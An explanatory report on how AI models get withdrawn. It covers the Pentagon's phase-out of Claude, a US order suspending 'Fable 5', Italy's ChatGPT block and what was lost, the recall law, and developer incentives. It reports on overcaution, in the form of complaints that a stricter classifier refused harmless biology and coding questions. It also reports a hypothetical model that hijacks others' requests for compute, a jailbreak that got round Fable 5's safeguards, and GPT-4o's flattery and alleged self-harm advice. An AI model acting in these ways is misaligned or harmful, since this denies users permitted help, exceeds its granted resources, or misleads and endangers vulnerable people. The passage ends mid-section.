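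On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, sent senior leaders a memo on how to carry out the ban. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that a unit could ask to keep Claude past the 180-day deadline only if the work was mission-critical, there was "no viable alternative", and the unit submitted a plan for reducing the risk. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, which had to certify by the same 180-day deadline that they had complied.

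Davies's memo directed officials to start with the systems behind critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. An engineer would usually start with the least important systems, where a faulty replacement does little damage. Starting with the critical systems makes sense only if the department considered dependence on Anthropic a bigger danger than a rushed change.

Replacement took most of the year. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its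 classified systems.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary and technology chief, told reporters on 10 September that "about 90%" had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk.

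The Pentagon therefore missed the president's deadline, which fell on 27 August, six months after the order. Michael gave his figure of 90% two weeks later. Exemptions under the March memo may have covered some of what remained.

### What the department had to redo

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks. It announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, on top of existing software and with no connection to weapons. The magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* also quotes a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on these networks, who said it was "simple to swap out the models".

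Palantir had to do more than replace the model in its Maven Smart System, which gives the military intelligence analysis and helps it choose targets. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters it contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that engineers had built with Claude Code, and one said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Military Times, which carried the report, put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at over $1 billion, so the company had the money and a strong reason to do the work quickly.

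Developers inside the Pentagon had also built agents to sift through large amounts of data, and expected to lose them in the move. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kahn, since analysts may have had a chatbot while programmers had agents. The programmers stood to lose more, because an analyst can type the same question into another chatbot, while an agent depends on its instructions, its tools and its builder's knowledge of how the model behaves.

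Each replacement then needed security approval. Kahn said even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An ordinary company also has to approve a new model, as Verint did, but doesn't have to certify the model for a classified network.

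Staff also had to learn the new models' weaknesses. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new models made different ones. She expected the risk to be only slightly higher, and to fade after the initial period. But an analyst who misses a new kind of error in an intelligence summary may pass it on to someone planning an operation.

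Contractors also had to certify that Anthropic's products were gone from their Pentagon work. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Alper that a company might struggle to show that its software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. This is harder than cancelling a Claude subscription, which can be done in a day, because a contractor may not know where all the code in its products came from.

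### Delay and a return to spreadsheets

Early in the phase-out, Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give Claude up. A Pentagon technologist said some people were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". That official said staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's work by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. An IT contractor said the department's technology staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

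These people spoke anonymously and most of them preferred Claude, so their accounts can't show how common the delays were. But delay could seem sensible. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to stall, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle before the deadline. Officials and contractors had to decide whether to commit to another company or to remove Claude so that they could quickly bring it back. If they prepared to bring it back, they would be putting effort into a model they had orders to remove. But anyone who rebuilt everything at once risked doing unnecessary work, as some of Cursor's customers did that autumn.

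They had some reason to expect the government to change its mind. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael reaffirmed the blacklist in early September after remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that two weeks later Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1 per user until the end of October, although the president had told every agency in February to stop using Claude immediately.

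Private companies moved much faster. Capital Brief reported within days of the order that defence start-ups were already replacing Claude, and that Reuters expected Lockheed Martin to remove it too. One investor, Harstrick, said most of his companies were involved in large defence contracts and interpreted the requirements very strictly. These companies had more to lose by waiting than a Pentagon employee did. They may also have had less to rebuild, since a start-up that uses Claude to write software can change tools without recertifying a military network.

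### Conflicting accounts of when it ended

Michael said on 10 September that all the work in Maven had moved "months ago", but the BBC's anonymous sources reportedly said in late September that Claude was still in Maven. Michael spoke on the record and was in a position to know, but he had led the dispute with Anthropic and had good reason to present the removal as nearly finished.

Both accounts could be accurate. Palantir also has Maven-related contracts with other national security agencies, so Claude could have been removed from the Pentagon's version but still running in another. Prompts and workflows written with Claude Code could also have stayed in Maven after Palantir changed the model, which some people might describe as Claude still being there. If neither explanation is right, either Michael or the BBC's sources were wrong about the most important system in the removal.

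The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, describes it as a share of the classified AI workload, but that could mean a share of programs, users or requests. The remaining 10% may have included the systems that were hardest to change.

There is some doubt even about the department's statement that it had stopped using Claude. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied that it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article. That answer doesn't rule out other uses, such as research or office work. The spokesperson's statement had no such qualifications, and Michael may have been speaking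 loosely in a live interview.

### Forecasts and outcome

| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A "seamless transition" within six months | Pete Hegseth | About eight months, with some staff doing tasks by hand |
| More than a month before the change could start in Iran operations | Cameron Stanley | Tests of replacements for classified systems continued in June |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Joe Saunders | The department said it had stopped using Claude after about eight months |
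| A settlement before the deadline | A federal agency's chief information officer | Still in court in November |

Michael reportedly expected minimal disruption, and said in September that the move had "been great". The Pentagon stopped using Claude months before the earliest point in Saunders's range, so the pessimists overestimated how long it would take. But Saunders was talking about replacing a whole system, while Palantir could keep most of Maven and change the model inside it, which should need less review. The department also rushed the migration and may have shortened its checks. The public accounts don't include how it certified the new models.

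A department can also stop using a model without replacing what it did. Suppose a unit used Claude for ten tasks, moved six to another model and went back to spreadsheets for the other four. It would have removed Claude completely but replaced it with another model for only 60% of the tasks. Nobody has published figures for how much of the Pentagon's work moved to other models and how much went back to older methods, so the Pentagon may not have recovered from losing Claude in the eight months it took to remove it.

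Accounts of the new models' quality also conflict. Early in the phase-out, an IT contractor called Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. But AI models can change a lot in six months, and the users were probably comparing a recent ChatGPT with a version of Claude from before the ban. Their preference is weak evidence about the two companies' current models, but it suggests that users can get over losing a favourite model once the replacement improves.

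Another official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users couldn't build agents or connect a model to their inbox. Most of the gap is probably due to those limits rather than the model. An organisation that changes models may lose more from weaker connections to its other software than from weaker answers.

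Michael said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, because another company might overtake its supplier at any time. The Pentagon now plans to use several models, which should make the next removal easier but means certifying each of them.

### How far the case applies to other users

The president ordered the removal because of a disagreement over contract terms. Nobody had found a fault in Claude that made it dangerous to keep running, so the Pentagon could go on using it for months, including in Iran. The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic's limits might obstruct a future operation, a concern compatible with a slow phase-out. If it had discovered that Claude was giving analysts false intelligence, it would have had to either keep using a model it couldn't trust or accept an immediate gap in its operations. We can't tell from the eight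 months how well it would have coped with that gap.

The Pentagon also had powers and money that few customers have. It approves its own classified systems, so it could review the replacements first, and it could order contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic and start phasing it out. A hospital or a bank can't speed up its regulator. But most businesses don't need clearance for classified networks. A company with a few simple prompts could finish in a week, while one with fine-tuned models and little money might take longer than the Pentagon did.

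Rival models were also available. xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in any lawful situation, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, according to Scientific American. Otherwise, the department would have had to grant many more exemptions or do without such models.

Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that, according to principles OpenAI published in July, its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These limits resemble the ones Anthropic wanted, but OpenAI's summary doesn't specify who decides whether a use counts as autonomous, which was a large part of the dispute. A customer that changes models to avoid one supplier's terms may find similar terms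 in the next contract.

### The court rulings and what has changed since October

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them. According to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), she found that it was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements and that the company had not received the hearing it was due beforehand. The removal continued because the second designation was still in force.

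On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld that second designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges took seriously Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down during an operation.

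The majority's reasoning depended partly on who controls a deployed model. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. But according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Developers need to be able to change a model after release to roll it back or add a safety restriction. The court counted this ability as a risk to the customer, which could give other military suppliers a reason to offer models that they cannot alter later.

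On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, it argued that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Two days later, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

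Anthropic estimates that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, though it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Smaller contractors that built products on Claude may find the uncertainty harder to cope with. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that they face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins.

Even if Anthropic wins in court, the Pentagon might not return to Claude. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic, wrote that the military should have wide latitude to choose the companies it works with. Pentagon staff have also spent months adapting their prompts, workflows and habits to other models, and they would have to redo much of that work if they switched back.

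## Withdrawals ordered by governments

The Pentagon acted as a customer when it removed Claude, and Anthropic could keep selling the model to almost everyone else. Governments have also used legal powers to withdraw models from the public. An Italian order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in 2023, and a US order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 worldwide for 19 days in 2026. Researchers have measured how both withdrawals affected programmers.

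### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked many requests about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to defend software against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that day and left its other models running.

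Under US export controls, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States also counts as an export, so Anthropic couldn't comply just by blocking traffic from abroad. It needed to know each user's nationality, which it says it had no reliable way to check in real time. A provider can use an internet address to estimate which country a user is in, but not their nationality, since a French engineer in Boston may share an office connection with her American colleagues.

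Checking nationality is harder through the API, because the provider may not know who typed a request. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that a business could give its foreign staff access to a controlled model through internal tools that call it automatically. The order took effect immediately, which left no time to build a nationality check. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order didn't apply to them.

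### The government's reason and Anthropic's objections

Most public information about the government's reason comes from Anthropic. The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a method, found and reported by Amazon researchers, for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the order, according to Greenberg Traurig.

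Anthropic replied that the reported technique allowed only routine defensive work. In the company's tests, other models, including less capable ones, found the same software flaws. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

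If Anthropic's tests were accurate, removing Fable 5 did little to keep this help from attackers, who could get it from models still on sale. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the results. Officials may also have worried about what else people could get from Fable 5 with the same technique. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, though it says the technique exposed none of those special abilities. The government hasn't published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether officials disagreed or wanted time to check.

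The government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms the next day and to the large cloud services soon afterwards.

In return, users got the stricter classifier, which blocks more harmless requests. Even before the suspension, Anthropic had given Fable 5's safeguards a wider safety margin than any earlier model's. Within days, users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and had become more restricted in coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board. Anthropic promised to reduce the false alarms but didn't say how common they were.

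Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, computing capacity for testing them, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In the draft, severity depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. No such scale existed in June, so Anthropic and the government had no agreed level of danger at which a model should be removed or restored.

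### Why the suspension was quick to carry out

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could stop access without users having to do anything. The model had also been available for only three days, and customers had been using other models the previous Monday. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's strongest remaining model, could take over most of the work.

Some companies were more exposed because their software automatically switches to the newest model. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check every tool that might still call Fable 5, including through an alias or a backup setting. It also warned that switching to another model might require a new review under their contracts or industry rules. If the order had come a year after launch, many more companies would have had to do this work, and some would have built products that no older model could run well.

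*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) measured what programmers lost. The study used GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, because Claude Code can record which model helped with each one. It followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

The comparison uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among people who kept the model from the change among those who lost it. This removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as a public holiday. The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the withdrawal.

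The developers switched almost at once. Fable 5 appeared in 82% of their pull requests before the order and in under 1% during the suspension, when Opus 4.8 appeared in about three-quarters. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the likely range was 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher). The developers also didn't slow down, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

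This is good evidence that the developers kept working, but weak evidence that Fable 5 was no better than Opus 4.8. About 93% of their pull requests were merged even before Fable 5 came out, so a better model could not have raised the figure much. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The merge rate therefore can't show whether the code got worse or took more effort to write.

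In the two weeks after Fable 5 returned, only 27% of these developers' pull requests named it. Some developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, but the terms of Fable 5's return may have contributed as much to the low figure. It was now blocking more harmless coding requests, and subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly usage allowance on it.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT

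*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model. Italy had done something similar three years earlier, but only within its own borders.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI discovered a fault that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority had issued the same kind of order against Replika in February. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and faced a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

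OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses from ChatGPT on 31 March and restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority gave no public warning and that the block had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was to the economy. This made the block a natural experiment, which researchers can study almost as if they had chosen at random who lost access. Programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT while those in France, Austria and other nearby countries kept it.

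### What happened to programmers' output in Italy

The best-known figure from the Italian block is a 50% fall in programmers' output. It comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which studied over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. The fall applies only to software releases, meaning finished versions that others can install, by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On a typical day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points for two working days. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

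*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) has since replaced that paper. It uses data on more than 36,000 people, adds Spain to the comparison, and covers the four working days before the block and the four after it. It finds no significant change in overall output, but Italian users closed fewer issues (bug reports or requests for improvements). The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%, or by about a third.

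Less experienced users, defined in the study as those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, became more productive. For the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to record any output, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving them wrong answers that they couldn't spot. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

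Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that the same block reduced productivity most among newer GitHub users. They compared developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 people in all, over 16 weeks. They measured productivity as the total number of new projects, changes to code and pull requests. This total fell by 6.4% in Italy during the block. Among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced users showed no significant change.

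Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to see the effects on software projects, which go through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly figures show a fall of about 8% in the first week of the block, which includes the days when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The two teams used different comparison countries and different cutoffs for who counted as a beginner, but it isn't clear that either choice would reverse the result. Together, the studies suggest that the average loss was modest, but they don't settle whether beginners gained or lost.

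They also measure only programming, and only on public projects. Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which may have made up for some of the loss. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this by comparing projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Productivity fell by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that few people switched to Copilot.

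### How quickly people got around the block

OpenAI identified Italian users by their internet addresses, so anyone who appeared to be in another country could still reach ChatGPT. People usually do this with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer in that country.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) estimated the change in demand for such tools by comparing Italy with other EU countries. Italian searches about VPNs, which Google reports on a relative scale rather than as a count, were 52 percentage points higher than expected on Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block. The increase faded over the next three days. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% that week.

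These figures show that many people looked for a way around the block within one working day, but not how many went on using ChatGPT. Employees probably found it harder to get around the block than people working at home, because companies often forbid the tools for doing so on work computers. In the studies of programmers, anyone who succeeded still counts as having lost access, so the measured losses are too small.

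Italy's order restricted access by location, so OpenAI could comply within a day without affecting other countries, though people could evade the block with a VPN. The US order restricted access by nationality. Anthropic couldn't separate users that way, so it switched Fable 5 off everywhere, and users couldn't get around the shutdown with a VPN.

### Companies and investors

Bertomeu and colleagues studied the share prices of Italian companies during the block. They measured each company's exposure to generative AI by how many of its workers' tasks ChatGPT could do or speed up. Compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe, the more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value relative to the less exposed ones. The effect was larger for small and new companies. The Italian stock market as a whole didn't change significantly.

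A 9% loss is far too large to come from four weeks of lost work alone. A company that earned nothing for four weeks would lose about 8% of one year's profit, and its share price reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Investors probably also worried about future AI rules. The exposed companies' share prices didn't recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which supports this explanation. The 9% loss is therefore better evidence of how a sudden government order affects investors' confidence than of how much these companies depended on ChatGPT.

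The same team found a more direct effect on financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. During the block, the analysts in Italy used less AI in their reports, according to software that detects AI-written text. They also issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. Because both groups covered the same companies, bad news about a company can't explain why the analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts.

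Unplanned outages provide another comparison. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023, according to a summary by Lee in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. Slides for *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) report a similar fall of 5.6% among individual investors. An outage is a poor guide to the effects of a long withdrawal, because traders who expect ChatGPT back soon can wait. Cheng told Lee that large financial institutions now use several AI tools, so losing one should matter less to them.

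### Losing one model and losing them all

Fable 5's users could switch to a slightly weaker model from the same company. Italians had fewer alternatives in April 2023, when Google hadn't yet launched its Bard chatbot in Europe. A government order covering every capable model would be harder on users than either withdrawal, but the studies of Fable 5 and Italy can't show how much harder.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten frequent users of language models in South Korea, mostly students, to stop using them entirely for four working days and keep a diary. Participants underestimated how long their work would take, and some accepted lower standards. One student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Another said she would have refused to take part if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one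 without ChatGPT. But some found that colleagues gave better help than the model had, and several felt that the work was more their own.

The participants had volunteered and knew when the experiment would end. Several postponed tasks until they could use a model again, which would have been much harder in a withdrawal with no end date. People may also have postponed work in Italy and during the Fable 5 suspension, since both companies said they were working to restore access. If people postpone their hardest work, a short withdrawal seems less disruptive than the same number of days in a long one.

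### What the law allows

Italy and the United States both used laws that were not written for AI. Italy relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and the United States relied on export controls. Greenberg Traurig calls the Fable 5 order the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

| Legal basis | Who acts | What they can require | Use so far |
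|---|---|---|---|
| EU privacy law (GDPR) | National data protection authorities | A temporary or permanent stop to processing personal data | Replika and ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 |
| US export controls | Department of Commerce | No access for foreign nationals without a licence | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
| US supply-chain laws | The Pentagon | Removal from military systems and contractors' military work | Claude, 2026 |
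| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers and national authorities | Repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall | Providers' duties postponed until at least December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | In force since August 2026; no known use |
| California and New York laws on frontier AI | State authorities | Published safety plans, incident reports and fines | No known order to withdraw a model |

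The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most explicit law on taking back AI systems. It defines a recall as any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after the provider has made it available to the organisations that use it. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Under these definitions, switching off Fable 5 for existing customers would have been a recall, and refusing to sell it to new ones would have been a withdrawal.

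High-risk systems under the Act include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell the organisations using it. If the system endangers people, the provider must also inform the authorities. A national authority that finds a violation can set a deadline of up to 15 working days for these steps. That could be very little time for a hospital or bank that has to test and approve a replacement.

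The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. Under the Act this is a request, but if the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and accept binding promises instead. Anthropic reached a similar settlement with the US government, but only after switching off Fable 5.

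A recall order also can't reach copies of open weights that people have already downloaded. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the EU AI Act's rules, so some of the models people have relied on longest are the last that have to comply.

US export controls work faster but suit the problem less well, because they restrict who may have a technology, and a faulty model can harm people of any nationality. The Fable 5 order had the effect of a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A company that had already verified its customers' nationality could have obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans, even if the model was dangerous to them.

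State laws rely mostly on disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

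## How developers decide whether to pull a model

Unless a government orders a withdrawal, the developer has to decide whether to pull a model, usually before it knows how dangerous the fault is. Pulling the model cuts revenue immediately and may drive customers to rivals, but leaving it running may harm people, and they or their families may sue.

### A simple rule

A company that counted only its own costs would pull a model when

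*p* × *H* × *s* > *R*

Here *p* is the probability that the model will cause serious harm if it stays in service, and *H* is the size of that harm in dollars. The share of the harm that the developer bears, through damages, fines and lost reputation, is *s*. *R* is what the withdrawal would cost the developer, which is only part of the reversal cost because users and customers bear the rest.

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion and the developer would bear 10% of it, so *H* × *s* is $10 billion. These numbers and the ones that follow are illustrative.

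| Developer's cost of withdrawal (*R*) | Probability of harm above which it pulls the model |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.1% |
| $100 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | 10% |

A developer would withdraw a small research demo at a risk of just over 0.1%, but would keep a flagship model deployed at a risk of 9% if withdrawing it cost $1 billion.

The developer's threshold can be too high or too low for society. If the withdrawal costs $3 billion and the developer bears $1 billion of that, society gains from it once the risk passes 3% ($3 billion ÷ $100 billion), but the developer waits until the risk reaches 10%. If customers would instead lose $19 billion on top of the developer's $1 billion, society gains only when the risk is above 20%, so the developer acts too early. In general, a developer waits too long when it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the reversal cost. This is most likely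 with very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $500 billion could cover at most a tenth of a $5 trillion disaster.

Withdrawing a model can also be less useful when rivals offer similar ones, because people who misused it may switch. O'Brien and colleagues worried that open models would quickly catch up with one that a developer had pulled. Anthropic made a similar point about Fable 5, saying that other models could find the same software flaws. The argument is sometimes correct, but every company with a comparable model can use it, and if they all do, none of them will act.

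The hardest number to estimate is *p*, and a company can avoid estimating it by demanding proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that an OpenAI post on safety leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was talking about releases, but a developer that applied the same standard to a model already in service would need *p* to be close to 100% before withdrawing it, even if it would lose little by doing so.

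### Responses short of a shutdown

Developers usually have options between doing nothing and removing a model completely. *Deployment Corrections*, the 2023 report by O'Brien and colleagues, sorts the possible responses into five groups, most of which appear in some form in the cases described earlier.

| Response | What it can involve | Similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Blocking some people, or admitting only approved ones | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors |
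| Limiting the amount of use | Caps on requests, users or applications | Bing Chat's 50 turns a day |
| Limiting abilities or features | Filtering answers, ending long sessions, reducing an agent's autonomy | Fable 5's stricter classifier |
| Limiting purposes | Forbidding high-stakes uses, cutting off tools or web browsing | Anthropic's contract terms on autonomous weapons, set in advance |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, or a ban on its return before an independent review | Tay; Lee Luda, whose model Scatter Lab decided to destroy |

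The rule above helps explain why companies so often choose a restriction. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 5%, with *H* × *s* still at $10 billion and *R* at $1 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million, too little to justify a withdrawal. A filter that costs $20 million and prevents 80% of the harm would cut that loss by $400 million, so it is clearly worth it. But once the filter is in place, only a fifth of the harm remains, and the developer would pull the model only if it thought the original risk was above 50%. A restriction makes a later withdrawal much less likely, which is reasonable if the filter does prevent 80% of the harm but dangerous if the developer has overestimated the filter's effect.

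O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers settle as much as possible before anything goes wrong, including writing down which events trigger a response and who may order it. In one of their invented scenarios, an advanced model starts hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power, and about 15% of its answers no longer match the question. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. At five in the morning, with the chief executive asleep, the head of the security team shuts the model down on their own authority. The report compares this shared authority to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line.

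Such a trigger works only for faults that users notice. It would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which users rated highly.

Preparation also makes a withdrawal cheaper. The report advises developers to reserve the right to pull a model in their contracts and to agree on backup systems with customers whose work affects people's safety. If these steps cut *R* from $1 billion to $200 million, the developer in the example would pull the model at a risk of 2% instead of 10%. The report also suggests that companies could pool their losses, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, which would lower *R*, and that governments could penalise a company that fails to pull a dangerous model promptly, which would raise *s*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on the same proposals, adds that developers need continuous logging and monitoring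 to support them.

Being able to correct a model later can also make a developer careless. O'Brien and colleagues feared that competition would lead companies to play down risks before launch and rely too much on fixing problems afterwards.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

A developer that leaves a harmful model in service may have to pay damages. OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over GPT-4o, though the plaintiffs' claims are still unproven.

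In February 2026 a California court combined twelve cases against OpenAI into a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the cases as arising from GPT-4o; the organisation represents some of the plaintiffs. There were at least 18 cases by June, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

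Three of the suits concern deaths that came after OpenAI rolled back the flattering update in April 2025:

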